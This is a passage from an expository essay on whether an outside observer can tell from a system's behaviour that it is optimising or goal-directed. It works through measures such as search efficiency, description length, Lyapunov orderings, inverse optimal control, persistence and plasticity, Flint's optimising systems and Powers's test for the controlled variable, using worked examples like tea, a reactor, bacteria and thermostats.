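A trajectory also records how long the system took to reach its end, which an observer can compare with how long an undirected search would have taken. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) base a measure of biological intelligence on this comparison. They divide the average amount of time, energy or other resource that a random walk uses to reach the goal by the average amount the system uses, then take the base-10 logarithm. The result, called search efficiency, is 0 when the system does no better than chance, and each additional point represents a further tenfold reduction in resource use compared with the random walk. Because the measure uses averages, one trajectory gives only one sample of the system's resource use.

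One of their two cases is *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba that can follow a chemical signal to food about 100 micrometres, or ten cell lengths, away. To estimate how long a random walk would take, Chis-Ciure and Levin square this distance and divide by a measured coefficient for how quickly the cells wander, 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. The result is 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, or roughly four to five and a half hours. A cell that follows the signal takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times faster, which is a search efficiency of 2.18 to 2.30. Another common formula for a random walk gives half the time, which lowers the efficiency to between 1.88 and 2.00.

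That is a small change, but the choice of blind search can matter much more. A glass bead the size of the amoeba, 10 micrometres across, sinks 100 micrometres in a dish of water in a little over a second. By the same formula, random jostling by water molecules would take more than two days to move it that far. The bead's search efficiency is then about 5.3, and its advantage over blind search is a thousand times the amoeba's. Arguably, the blind search should include gravity, since gravity acts on the bead whatever it does, and Chis-Ciure and Levin do require the random walk to face the same constraints and costs as the real system. Including gravity reduces the bead's score to about zero. But the observer then has to decide beforehand which influences belong to the surroundings and which to the searcher, just as the observer of Dynasys had to decide whether to use a map of the craters.

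Their other case depends even more on the model. In 37 days, a flatworm can regrow a head that tolerates barium chloride, a poison it would not normally meet. The calculation assumes that the worm must find the right combination of 10 genes among 2,700 that respond to the poison, and that 100,000 stem cells each try one combination every 30 hours. This gives a search efficiency of about 21. If five genes were enough, the result would be only 8.6. A blind process that changed one gene at a time and kept each improvement might be faster still. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that the measure is only as good as its model of blind search, but argue that using it at least makes people state their assumptions. Because the measure depends on that model, it is more useful for comparing systems that everyone agrees are searching than for telling whether a system is searching.

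### Following description length over time

Altair proposes that a system is being optimised when its description length falls, which avoids having to choose a blind search. An observer could calculate an upper limit on the description length at each moment and look for a decline. But when the underlying physics is reversible, the description length of the whole system's state can hardly fall.

To see why, suppose that the states are discrete, that a program can compute the rule, and that no two states ever lead to the same next state. Someone who knows the end state can then recover the start by running the rule backwards for the right number of steps. If they have no formula for the backward step, they can try one state after another until they find the one that leads to the state they have. A program that does all this needs only a description of the end state, the rule, the number of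 steps and some fixed instructions. It prints the start, so the shortest description of the start can't be longer than this program. Writing K for description length,

K(start) ≤ K(end) + K(rule) + K(elapsed time) + constant.

Suppose the start state takes a million bits to describe, the rule takes 1,000, and the system runs for a billion steps. Specifying the number of steps takes about 30 bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. The end state must therefore take at least about 999,000 bits, less the constant. The rule, which stays the same throughout, accounts for nearly all of the possible reduction. For someone who already knows the rule, the state's description can shrink only by the bits for the elapsed time and the constant, a few dozen out of a million. A drop of 1,000 bits for them would need close to 2<sup>1,000</sup> steps.

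So the test has to use something less than the exact state of a whole reversible system. It could follow a subsystem, which can become simpler as long as the complexity goes elsewhere. Daniel C lists three ways an agent can make this happen. It can release heat into the environment, as a freezer does. It can record the subsystem's original state in its own memory, as Maxwell's demon does with the gas. Or, if it already holds the relevant information, it can erase the copy in the subsystem without making anything else more complicated. For example, if a photograph shows exactly where everything in a messy room was, tidying the room loses no information about the mess.

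The observer could also describe the system coarsely, for example by recording the proportion of milk in each cubic millimetre of a cup of tea. Many exact states share one coarse description, so nobody could run the coarse history backwards, and the inequality no longer applies. Or the observer could study a system whose rule is irreversible, such as Conway's Game of Life, in which many patterns can lead to the same next pattern.

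All of these options bring back false alarms. A pond simplifies as it freezes because it releases heat into the air. Milk forms complicated swirls when first poured, but its coarse description becomes simple again once it has spread evenly. In the Game of Life, a live cell with no live neighbours dies, so a board with a thousand live cells scattered irregularly and far apart goes blank in one step, and its description shrinks by thousands of bits. A fall in description length shows that a system has become more orderly, but it takes other evidence to tell whether an optimiser caused the change.

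### Two systems with one curve

A small example shows that a better measure of the curve would not solve the problem. Let x be the difference between a cup of tea's temperature and that of the room. In suitable units, the tea cools at a rate of twice this difference:

dx/dt = −2x.

Now let x be the difference between a chemical reactor's temperature and its target. The reaction gives off more heat as the reactor gets hotter, so without control any difference would grow. A control system adds or removes heat at a rate u:

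dx/dt = x + u.

The control system measures x and sets u = −3x. Substituting this into the equation gives dx/dt = x − 3x = −2x, which is the equation for the tea. If both start at a difference of 8, both are at about 1.08 after one unit of time and 0.15 after two. A more accurate thermometer would not help tell them apart, because the curves are identical.

The control is also the best possible one for a simple goal. Suppose that the designers want to minimise 3x² + u², added up over all future time, so that both a wrong temperature and heavy use of the control are costly. Let the lowest achievable total from a difference of x be px², for some number p. Under the best control, the cost being paid at each moment exactly matches the fall in the total still to come, and no other control can do better. So the lowest possible value of

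3x² + u² + 2px(x + u)

must be zero. This expression is lowest when u = −px. Putting that back in gives 3 + 2p − p² = 0, whose positive solution is p = 3. The best control is therefore u = −3x, exactly what the control system does.

Every measure in this section gives the tea and the reactor the same result if the observer makes the same assumptions about both. For example, if the default distribution spreads x evenly between −8 and 8 and smaller differences rank higher, both systems gain about 2.9 bits per unit of time, without any dip. An observer who knew how each system worked could use different defaults, because the reactor would overheat without its control system and the tea has no control system to remove. But the observer can't learn this from the curve. An experiment that disconnected the reactor's control system would distinguish the two immediately.

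### Orderings that always exist

An observer learns little from finding an ordering of states that a single trajectory moves up, because such an ordering is too easy to find. If the system never returns to an earlier state, the observer can rank its states by when they occurred, and the trajectory will rise all the way. This is the same problem as choosing a target after seeing the result.

Requiring one ordering to work for every trajectory of the system is much stricter, but a theorem by Charles Conley guarantees that such an ordering exists in a very wide range of cases. His *Isolated Invariant Sets and the Morse Index* (1978) treats systems that change continuously in a compact state space, which roughly means one that is bounded and includes its own edges. Every such system has a continuous function of the state that never increases along any trajectory. The function strictly decreases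 except at chain-recurrent states, which are those the system could return to with the help of arbitrarily small pushes. These include resting points and all the states on repeating cycles.

If states with lower values of Conley's function rank higher, the system never moves down the ordering. So a system with these properties moves up some ordering whenever it is not recurring. The theorem does not guarantee that the ordering is simple or that anyone would have thought of it beforehand, so an observer who named the right ordering in advance would still have learned something. For a frictionless pendulum with limited energy, the theorem is uninformative, because every state is chain recurrent and the function can be constant.

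An observer might then require steepest descent, a stricter test than movement in the right direction. In steepest descent, which many optimisation algorithms use, the system always moves in the direction that lowers some function fastest. A system that moves this way is called a gradient system. But which direction is steepest depends on the metric, the rule for measuring distance at each state. Stretching a map in one direction, for example, changes which path on the ground crosses its contours at right angles.

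A strict Lyapunov function is a smooth function of a system's state that falls at a nonzero rate whenever the system is moving. In *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function* (2012), Bárta, Chill and Fašangová proved that if a system has such a function and its velocity varies continuously with its state, then wherever it is moving, it is a gradient system for that function in some metric.

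Bárta, in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, builds the metric by modifying an arbitrary starting metric. At each state, the new metric keeps the old distances along the contour of the Lyapunov function but defines the system's direction of motion as perpendicular to that contour. With a suitable choice of scale, the motion is then steepest descent by definition. Different starting metrics generally produce different metrics, so the construction does not pick out one as the system's own.

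A damped spring is an example, with stretch x and velocity y, where dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −2x − 2y. If someone stretches it and lets go, it overshoots its resting length by about 4% of the original stretch before settling. If states are ranked by distance from the resting length, the spring's state briefly gets worse during the overshoot. But the quantity 2x² + xy + y² falls at every moment until the spring is at rest, so under some metric the whole movement is steepest descent on that quantity.

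The one exception is the resting point itself. Bárta shows that when trajectories spiral into a resting point, as they do here, no metric of this kind extends continuously to that point, even with a different twice-differentiable Lyapunov function. This rules out one mathematical description of the spring, but not the presence of an optimiser. Steepest descent could still be informative if the observer chose the metric for independent reasons, for example because it measured the energy each movement uses.

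### Recovering a goal from behaviour

The remaining possibility is to start with the behaviour and work back to the goal. The engineer Rudolf Kalman studied this for control systems in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). He assumed that the observer knows both how the system would behave without control and the control rule, which responds in proportion to the state. He looked for a cost that the rule minimises over unlimited time, in the same general form as 3x² + u², where being away from the target is never rewarded. Some rules keep a system stable without minimising any such cost. For one to exist, the general form of Kalman's condition requires that the feedback never amplifies a disturbance at any frequency.

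In the reactor, the condition sets a minimum for the gain, which is the number by which the control system multiplies x. A gain of g is optimal for the cost (g² − 2g)x² + u². With a gain of 3, this is 3x² + u². With a gain of 1.5, the reactor is still stable, since dx/dt = x − 1.5x = −0.5x, but the cost is −0.75x² + u², which rewards being at the wrong temperature. The gain must therefore be at least 2, which means the controlled difference must shrink at least as fast as the uncontrolled difference would grow.

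Kalman's condition can therefore rule out some goals, which the theorems about orderings cannot do. But a gain of 1.5 could still be optimal for a different kind of cost. For example, the cost (u + 1.5x)² is zero exactly when u = −1.5x, which is what the control system already does. Passing the test also doesn't show that there is an optimiser. An observer could describe the tea's cooling as dx/dt = −x + u, with u = −x, and call half of it natural cooling and half control. This imaginary control passes Kalman's test, and the cost it minimises is again 3x² + u². To avoid this mistake, the observer has to know what the system would do without control, and can't learn that from either temperature curve.

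Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that the problem remains even when the observer knows what the system would do in every situation. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, and many different pairs produce it. The reactor's control rule has at least three explanations:

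- it minimises 3x² + u² perfectly;
- it wants to maximise 3x² + u² and always chooses the worst possible control for doing so;
- it has no goal and simply multiplies x by −3.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation is not a reliable way to find the true one. The second explanation differs from the first only in reversing the goal and the planner, so it takes almost no longer to describe. The third doesn't need to include a cost. In general, some of these unhelpful pairs of goal and planner are always about as simple as the simplest pair available.

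Their result concerns which goal a system has and how well it pursues it. An observer can still predict behaviour, since all the explanations give the same predictions. The observer may also be able to infer goals by adding what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation of behaviour alone can't supply. For example, the observer might assume that the reactor's designers were reasonably competent and didn't want it to overheat. That would exclude the second explanation, but the assumption would have to come from the observer's knowledge of engineers.

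## Many trajectories: basins, disturbances and counterfactual runs

One temperature curve could not distinguish the cooling tea from the controlled reactor, but an observer who can watch a system many times can check whether it reaches the same end from different starts, and whether it still does so after a disturbance. In the mid-twentieth century, several writers tried to define goal-directed behaviour by these two patterns, so that a homing torpedo or a bacterium could qualify without anyone having to say that it had a mind.

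### Persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, trace this approach to Gerd Sommerhoff and R. B. Braithwaite. Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must be able to modify its behaviour to reach its target. In 1953, Braithwaite emphasised movement towards a goal under a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel later required two properties, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to a goal if it can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes, like a torpedo that finds the target ship whether it starts to the south or to the west. It is persistent if it adjusts when something threatens to stop it, like a torpedo that turns back towards the ship after the sounds of passing whales have drawn it off course.

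A rival approach from 1943 defined goal-directedness by negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the behaviour. Israel Scheffler objected that people have searched for the philosopher's stone, which can't send a signal because it doesn't exist. Nagel also considered defining goals by an internal program. Suppes (1980), in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, agrees with Nagel that we attribute goals to behaviour without being able to examine any program that controls it, and an observer who has only trajectories is in the same position.

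However, a recording contains only the disturbances that happened, while persistence also concerns those that might have happened. In *The property of goal‐directedness*, Tugby sees reasons to state Nagel's theory in terms of what a system would do, but finds it hard to do this without circularity, triviality or counterexamples. He compares the problem to defining dispositions. For example, a well-wrapped glass is still fragile even though it would survive a fall. Similarly, a thermostat whose fuse blows whenever someone opens a window would not correct for the cold air, but it may still be regulating the temperature while the window is shut.

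### Nagel's independence condition

A marble in a bowl is plastic, because it reaches the bottom from any side, and persistent, because it rolls back there after a push. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem, because a great many systems that settle into a steady state behave the same way. Nagel recognised the problem and accepted that the label "goal-directed" would be superfluous if it applied to nearly all processes.

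He therefore added a third requirement, that the variables controlling a goal-directed system be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one can occur with any value of the others. His example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. When the concentration changes, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it. The body's organisation, rather than a law of nature, links a particular concentration to a particular rate of kidney activity. In a simple pendulum, by contrast, the force that pulls the bob back follows directly from gravity and the bob's position.

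Nagel did not make it clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau tries five readings and rejects them all.

| What the condition requires | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables affect the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because the band's length changes with the temperature |
| At least two independent forces restore the system | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back |
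| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the water in the blood |
| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing forces | Most goal-directed systems fail, because their corrections have to match the disturbances |
| The restoring and disturbing forces are independent except where the system itself links them | A marble in a bowl passes, because shattering the bowl breaks the link |

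Nagel gave the last reading in reply to an earlier critic. He illustrated it with the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms spread and reduce the steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so the link between them comes from how the machine is built.

A defender of Nagel could answer Bedau's example of the shattered bowl by requiring both sides to survive the separation. Disconnecting the governor leaves both an engine and a set of arms, whereas shattering the bowl leaves no restoring force that could be independent of anything. But an ordinary weight on a spring would still meet this stricter condition. The weight can be anywhere, whatever the stretch of the spring, when the two are apart, but the spring brings it back to one place when they are attached.

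Bedau also rejects two ways of avoiding the problem. One is to count every system that settles into a stable state as goal-directed, but then a faulty regulator has the goal of reaching whatever wrong state it settles into. The other is to make goals depend on human interest, but then an organism that nobody has discovered has none. He concludes that Nagel's approach fails because it tries to define goals without referring to value. An observer of trajectories could hardly use that conclusion as a test, since a recording shows where a system went but not whether going there was good for anything.

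### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea took behaviour that almost everyone would call goal-directed and measured how persistent and plastic it was, rather than searching for a definition of goal-directedness.

To measure persistence, they count a move as good if it brings the system closer to the goal. Suppose that G out of N moves are good, and that a system moving at random would make a good move with probability R. Then

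persistence = (G/N − R) ÷ (1 − R).

Persistence is 0 for a system that does no better than chance and 1 for one that makes only good moves. On an open line, half of all random moves are good, so R is 0.5. Boundaries change R by limiting where the system can go. In a corner where every available move leads towards the goal, R is 1 and persistence is undefined.

Plasticity depends on how much further a system travels when it starts further away. To calculate it, Lee and McShea plot typical path length against starting distance, fit a straight line and divide 1 by its slope. Plasticity is 1 if every extra metre of starting distance adds one metre to the path, and 0.25 if it adds four.

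Their first demonstration used recordings of *E. coli* in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. The bacteria swim straight, tumble, then set off in a random direction, and they swim longer between tumbles when the concentration is rising. In the second, one person searched a metal plate with a fingertip for a heat source hidden underneath. The person did 40 runs, moving along the lines of a grid, and the experimenters moved the source between runs. The table gives persistence for one part of each experiment.

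| | Good moves | Expected by chance | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria, in one band of the channel | 52.2% | 50% | 0.04 | 0.71 or 0.50, depending on the finishing line |
| Person, 3 to 4 grid units from the heat | 70.8% | 44.2% | 0.48 | 0.18 |

The bacteria favour the right direction so slightly that an observer would miss it in a short recording. If moves were independent, it would take about 2,500 of them to put a persistence of 0.04 two standard errors above zero. Lee and McShea had 27,803 half-second moves from that band alone.

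The person could usually feel the heat from about four grid units (10 centimetres) away. Within that distance, persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48. Between 4 and 12 units, where the person could usually feel nothing, it was lower but still above zero, at 0.09 to 0.26. Lee and McShea attribute this partly to a tendency to move away from the edges and towards unexplored parts of the plate. So sensible exploration can raise the score even when the searcher has no information about where the goal is.

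The bacteria's plasticity scores are less reliable because they come only from bacteria that reached the finishing line while the camera was following them, which favours short, direct paths. Lee and McShea acknowledge this selection but doubt that it biases the slope systematically. Applying the same selection to bacteria in a channel without the chemical would show how much of the apparent directness comes from leaving out bacteria that weren't filmed reaching the line.

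Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and that it has at least two partly independent components, persistence and plasticity. The bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, while the person had the reverse. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two species because the experiments were so different, which also weakens the contrast as evidence for independence. They illustrate independence better with a thought experiment, in which someone who zigzags so finely that each step brings them only slightly closer to the goal has high persistence but low plasticity.

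Neither measure solves the problem of the bowl. A marble sinking slowly through honey in a round bowl moves straight towards the bottom the whole way, so it scores 1 on both measures, higher than the bacteria or the person. If the observer treats gravity as part of the background, as with the sinking glass bead, a marble without a goal would also make only good moves, so R would be 1 and persistence would be undefined. Lee and McShea do not claim to settle such cases. They set no score above which a system is goal-directed, and their method requires the observer to know where the goal is.

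### Flint's optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines optimisation as movement from a broad basin to a smaller target set despite disturbances. This definition uses the same two patterns, but applies them to a whole system instead of a part that pursues something.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It stores an estimate x and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, later steps still bring it to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after similar interference. A building crew sealed in a chamber with its materials is robust in the same way, because it would replace a few walls that someone removed overnight.

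Flint describes the program's basin as every number that the computer can represent, but the code in the essay has a smaller one. Starting values between 0 and about 15.8 lead to the right answer. Changing the estimate to −1 makes the program approach −1.414, which minimises the same function but is not the intended answer. Changing it to 100 makes the next estimate about −3,900, and the estimates then grow in magnitude until the program fails. Flint's error does not affect the definition, but an observer who inferred the basin from the program's purpose, without testing it, would also overestimate its size.

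Flint also gives two examples that the definition excludes. If someone moves one billiard ball while several are bouncing around a table, the balls will probably stop in a different arrangement. If someone pushes a satellite, it enters a new orbit and does not tend to return to the old one. But a reader pointed out that thin air gradually slows many satellites until they fall to Earth. Relative to the target "wreckage on the ground", such a satellite is an optimising system, and the rockets that keep it in orbit are a disturbance. So the classification depends on which target the observer chooses and what they count as part of the system.

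Flint compares optimising systems in three ways:

- Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be.
- Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides clearly, but a tree does not.
- Retargetability is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target. Reversing a sign in a robot's code could make it carry a ball to the top of a valley instead of the bottom. To change the shape of a tree's leaves, someone would have to alter the genes in all its cells at once.

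A ball rolling into a valley and a ball moved by a robot differ in robustness by degree. A barrier across the slope stops the rolling ball, but a capable robot lifts its ball over. Retargetability separates the two cases more sharply, because generally no microscopic change would make the rolling ball end up somewhere else. But retargetability is harder to test from outside, because the observer has to find the one small change that redirects the robot among the many that only break it.

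### Objections and replies

According to the review published beneath Flint's essay, the definition is just the usual definition of an attractor, and the part about disturbances is redundant because a push that leaves the system inside its basin puts it in another state from which it will reach the target. Flint accepts that the two concepts are very close and aims mainly to apply the idea to systems that include whatever is doing the optimising.

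The reviewer is right if the observer knows the complete state, and the point applies to Nagel too. Recovering from a disturbance is then the same as starting from the state the disturbance produced, so persistence adds nothing to plasticity. Lee and McShea likewise allow persistence to mean a tendency to move towards the goal from any point. Persistence and plasticity can still differ for an observer who sees only part of the state. A torpedo diverted by whales may pass through the same point as a newly launched one but with a different rudder angle, so watching new launches would not necessarily show how it recovers.

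Another objection is that "smaller" is vague. One reader asked whether a system would qualify if its target set left out just one possible state. Flint counts the universe as at best an extremely weak optimising system, because the disordered states it tends towards make up almost all of its possible states. Another reader argued that a system that gathers nearly everything into its target set should count as a strong one.

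Measuring the target in bits is a compromise. If all states have equal weight, reaching a target scores about 0.0014 bits when 999 in every 1,000 states are targets, and about 10 bits when only 1 in 1,000 is. This removes the need for a sharp boundary, but the observer has to assign weights to the states, which brings back the problem of choosing a default distribution.

The definition also seems to leave out some programs that plainly solve optimisation problems, such as one that finds the minimum of a simple function by using algebra to work out where the slope is zero. This program has no estimate that improves as it runs, and an error halfway through would make its answer wrong. Flint replied that most numerical methods in practical use do improve an estimate step by step, but conceded that the definition doesn't match the ordinary use of "optimisation". Flint is mainly interested in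 processes that correct errors on the way to a target.

Another commenter tried to count the one-step program as an optimising system by treating the memory location for its answer as the system. That location can start with any contents and always ends up holding the solution. The original critic replied that this would make every deterministic program with an output an optimising system. The critic seems right, because the argument would hold even if the output were not a minimum. An observer could notice that the program finds minima by running it on many functions and checking each answer. Those runs would vary the problem, whereas Flint's test varies the state of a system working on one problem.

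Finally, the definition includes the ball in the valley. Dovetail accepts a definition this broad, but Nagel did not. Either way, someone looking for agents has to do more than find a basin.

Even the broad concept needs a time limit. Flint notes that anything in a sealed chamber runs out of power and decays, so every system eventually leaves its target set. One remedy is to say that a system is optimising up to a certain time. Dovetail similarly suggests that optimisation can be a temporary property of a trajectory.

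### The bottle cap and comparable runs

Filan's bottle cap raises a different problem, because preventing things from getting worse can be an achievement. Flint excludes the capped bottle because the water starts in the target set and stays there, and because a molecule placed outside does not tend to return. This seems right for the system as a whole, but an observer might still want to measure the difference the cap makes.

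Altair's draft *The optimization toolbox* proposes to do so with "counterfactual optimisation". The observer takes the bits that a trajectory gains over a period, which may be negative, and subtracts the average gain of a set of comparable runs over the same period:

counterfactual optimisation = gain of this run − average gain of the comparable runs.

In an invented example, four open bottles and one capped bottle, all full, travel in the back of a cart. The observer ranks fuller bottles higher and uses a default distribution in which a bottle is full with probability 1/8, two-thirds full with probability 1/8, one-third full with probability 1/4 and empty with probability 1/2. These levels score 3, 2, 1 and 0 bits respectively.

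| Bottle | Level at the end | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Open, first | Two-thirds full | −1 |
| Open, second | One-third full | −2 |
| Open, third | One-third full | −2 |
| Open, fourth | Empty | −3 |
| Capped | Full | 0 |

The open bottles gain −2 bits on average and the capped bottle gains 0, so the capped bottle's counterfactual optimisation is 0 − (−2) = 2 bits, even though its level never rose.

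The score depends on which runs are compared. If the other four bottles also had caps, the average gain would be zero and so would the score. The same calculation can remove a crater's credit for collecting probes, because if every probe gains five bits by rolling down, each has a counterfactual optimisation of zero. But a successful rocket would also score zero if all the comparable runs were equally successful rockets. To credit the guidance system, the observer has to include flights without a working one. Altair leaves the choice of comparison runs open, suggesting either all possible starting conditions or a sample of them.

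A score of two bits also does not make the cap an optimiser, which was Filan's point. A reader of Altair's draft suggested that robustness explains the difference better, because a cap stops keeping the water in if its surroundings change. For example, if someone drills a hole in the side of the bottle, the cap does nothing, whereas a thirsty traveller might plug the hole with a finger.

### Flipping cells in the Game of Life

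Altair proposes to map robustness to disturbances in Conway's Game of Life. The test would start with a glider gun, a pattern that repeatedly produces small moving patterns called gliders, on an otherwise empty board. States with more gliders would rank higher. The experimenter would disturb the board by flipping one cell, run it for 1,000 generations and count the gliders, then repeat this for each of the other cells. The best-known gun makes a glider every 30 generations, so an undamaged one would produce about 33 in that time.

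Altair expects most flips either to make no difference or to reduce the number of gliders to nearly zero. If so, the gun would not fail gracefully. The draft marks the calculation as still to do and gives no results.

The share of harmless flips depends partly on the size of the board. Flipping a blank cell far from the gun and its gliders has no lasting effect, because an isolated live cell dies at once. Doubling the size of the board would add many such cells and make the gun look more robust, even though it was just as fragile. Counting the harmful flips, or testing only cells in and around the gun, would largely avoid this problem.

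In systems with continuous variables, the experimenter could instead calculate how quickly the optimisation score changes as each variable changes. Altair notes that the results may not be comparable, because position and momentum have different units. He also doubts that one number can represent robustness. He prefers to take a probability distribution over the states the system might be in and look at the average and spread of the resulting scores.

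The same kind of test could help locate an optimiser. If changing a group of cells destroys the optimisation, Altair would provisionally say that the optimiser is in those cells. A change outside the optimiser could also destroy it by creating a moving pattern that hits it, but flipping cells one at a time should avoid most such cases. He suggests something like a binary search, which repeatedly divides the board and tests the parts, might narrow down the location.

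However, small changes can miss a part that has backups. Flint notes that altering the DNA in one cell of a tree would probably not affect its growth, because the other cells have their own copies. Testing one cell at a time would therefore suggest that DNA doesn't matter. Altering the DNA in larger groups of cells would show that it does, but would also be more likely to cause damage unrelated to the optimiser's location. Altair reports no trial of the location method either.

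### Letting one part react

J Bostock developed a more precise comparison and tried it in simulations. It asks whether a chosen part of a system reduces the effect of an earlier change on a later variable. The calculation has five steps:

1. Record one trajectory, and choose an earlier variable, a later variable and a candidate part.
2. Change the earlier variable slightly and run the system again with everything free to react.
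3. Make the same change in another run, but hold the candidate part to the values it had in the original trajectory.
4. Divide the change in the later variable when the part could react by the change when it could not.
5. Find the value that this ratio approaches as the initial change gets smaller, ignore any minus sign, and take minus its natural logarithm.

The score is in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A positive score means the part's reactions reduce the later change, and a negative score means they amplify it. The later variable's units cancel because the variable is the same in both runs.

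The reactor whose temperature curve matched the tea's is a simple example. If it starts 0.1 hotter, its temperature after one unit of time differs from the original run by about 0.014 when the control system can react, and by 0.27 when the control system's output stays as it was. The ratio is about 0.05, which gives the control system a score of 3 nats. The method detects control that the original curve didn't show, but only because the second and third runs treated the control system differently.

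Bostock's more realistic thermostat has limited power. It heats or cools at a constant rate unless the temperature is within one degree of its 25-degree setting, where its output is proportional to the error. While a room is well below that range, the thermostat scores zero despite heating at full power, because a room that starts slightly warmer gets the same heating and the difference between the two runs doesn't shrink. The score becomes positive only once the temperature enters the range.

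To measure the thermostat's effect over a wider range, Bostock added up one minus the ratio for all starting temperatures from 5 to 45 degrees. After ten units of time, the total was 19.96 when the thermostat could change the temperature by one degree per unit of time, and 9.98 when it had half that power. The total is about equal to the number of degrees by which the spread of temperatures shrinks. At full power, the coldest room warms from 5 to 15 degrees and the hottest cools from 45 to 35, so the spread shrinks from 40 degrees to 20. Halving the width of the proportional range changed the total only slightly, to 19.61.

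Bostock next used the Lorenz system, three equations whose variables, *a*, *b* and *c*, can settle down or behave chaotically depending on one parameter. In the first simulation all three variables approached zero, but *a* had a negative score for its effect on the other two after a small change to *b*. Near zero, an increase in *b* raises *a*, which raises *b* again, so *a*'s reaction makes the change last longer. A system can therefore have an attractor even when one of its parts prolongs a disturbance.

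Changing c instead made the formula fail for a short time. The later difference was positive in one run and negative in the other, so the ratio was negative and had no real logarithm. Ignoring the minus sign gives an ordinary score but hides that the part's reaction reversed the direction of the change.

In the chaotic simulations, the differences became large and fluctuated wildly, and the scores were mostly negative. This fits the usual description of chaos, in which small differences grow. When Bostock held *a* fixed for only the first ten units of time, its amplifying effect stayed limited. The scores also remained mostly similar when the initial change was ten or a hundred times smaller, which suggests that the measure is well defined even in chaotic simulations. This is plausible because, over any fixed time, a smooth system's response to a small enough change is roughly proportional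 to that change, although the ratio can be very large in a chaotic system.

The measure still does not exclude ordinary physics. In the damped spring from the previous section, the velocity can serve as the candidate part. If the starting position changes slightly, about 51% of the change remains after one unit of time when the velocity responds to it, and 100% remains when the velocity keeps its original values. The velocity therefore scores about 0.68 nats for regulating the position, although there is no control device. A marble near the bottom of a bowl follows the same kind of equation, so it would also get a positive score.

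The observer also has to choose the candidate part, the two variables and the time between them, and a different choice may reverse the sign. Ordinary recordings usually don't include a run in which one part kept its old values while everything around it reacted. Producing such a run takes a few lines of code in a simulation, but in a physical system someone has to disconnect the part and drive it by other means.

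## Experiments that disturb the system or change its rules

When the system is a person or an animal, an experimenter can seldom hold one part of it at its old values while the rest reacts. The control engineer William Powers devised the test for the controlled variable, which requires access only to the system's surroundings.

### Disturbing a guessed goal

In one test, the experimenter guesses which variable the system is keeping steady, disturbs that variable, and checks whether the system's output cancels the disturbance. *Control blindness* (Willett, Marken and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone controlling the temperature of a shower. If someone else in the building turns on a hot tap, the shower should get colder. If it stays warm because the person turns the handle, the experimenter keeps the guess, but if it gets colder and the person does nothing, the experimenter tries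 another.

Let p be the difference between the water's temperature and the one the person wants, d the change that the disturbance would cause by itself, and o the change that the person causes. Then p = o + d. If the person's correction is G times the remaining difference, o = −Gp, which gives

p = d ÷ (1 + G).

With a gain G of 99, the person's output cancels 99% of the disturbance, and only 1% reaches the controlled variable. The controlled variable therefore hardly responds to the disturbance, while the actions that control it vary almost as much as the disturbance does. This means that the variable that moves most is usually not the one being controlled, and is a poor guide to the goal.

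In *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, the psychologist Richard Marken turns the test into a computer game. The player uses a mouse to steer one of three characters. The mouse moves all three, but the computer adds a different disturbance to each and continuously calculates the correlation between each character's movements and its disturbance. The character with the lowest correlation is probably the one the player is steering, because the player has to cancel that character's disturbance to move the character where they want.

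For a rough estimate, suppose that each character's position is the mouse's movement plus its own disturbance, and that the three disturbances are independent and vary as much as the path the player wants to follow. With a gain of 99, the steered character's movements have a correlation of about 0.01 with its disturbance. For each of the other characters, the correlation is about 0.58, because the mouse doesn't cancel their disturbances. The method works less well if the player tries to keep a character still, because the character's small remaining movements could then follow its disturbance closely. The computer would also have to consider the size of the movements.

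Marken says nobody can identify the steered character just by looking at the screen. A spectator sees three moving characters, any one of which could be following the path the player wants while the others are carried along. By comparing the characters' positions, the spectator could work out the differences between their disturbances, but not the disturbances themselves. The computer has those values because it generated them. In a 1979 magazine article quoted on the website MindReadings, Powers called such methods "the nearest approach I know of to mind reading".

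People can miss the goal even when they can see the disturbance. Willett and colleagues filmed two people holding pens in opposite ends of a knotted rubber band. The demonstrator moved one pen around a whiteboard, and the volunteer used the other to keep the knot over a dot. Viewers watched the 32-second video and guessed the volunteer's instructions.

| Viewers | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
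| First study | 102 | 0 |
| Online study, those new to the demonstration | 203 | 26 (13%) |
| Third study, told to watch the knot | 40 | 5 (13%) |
| Third study, told to watch the volunteer's pen | 39 | 4 (10%) |

Many thought the volunteer was drawing something, and one suggested two kangaroos boxing. Others thought the volunteer was copying the demonstrator or doing the opposite. Telling people to watch the knot made almost no difference, so their mistakes were not simply due to looking elsewhere.

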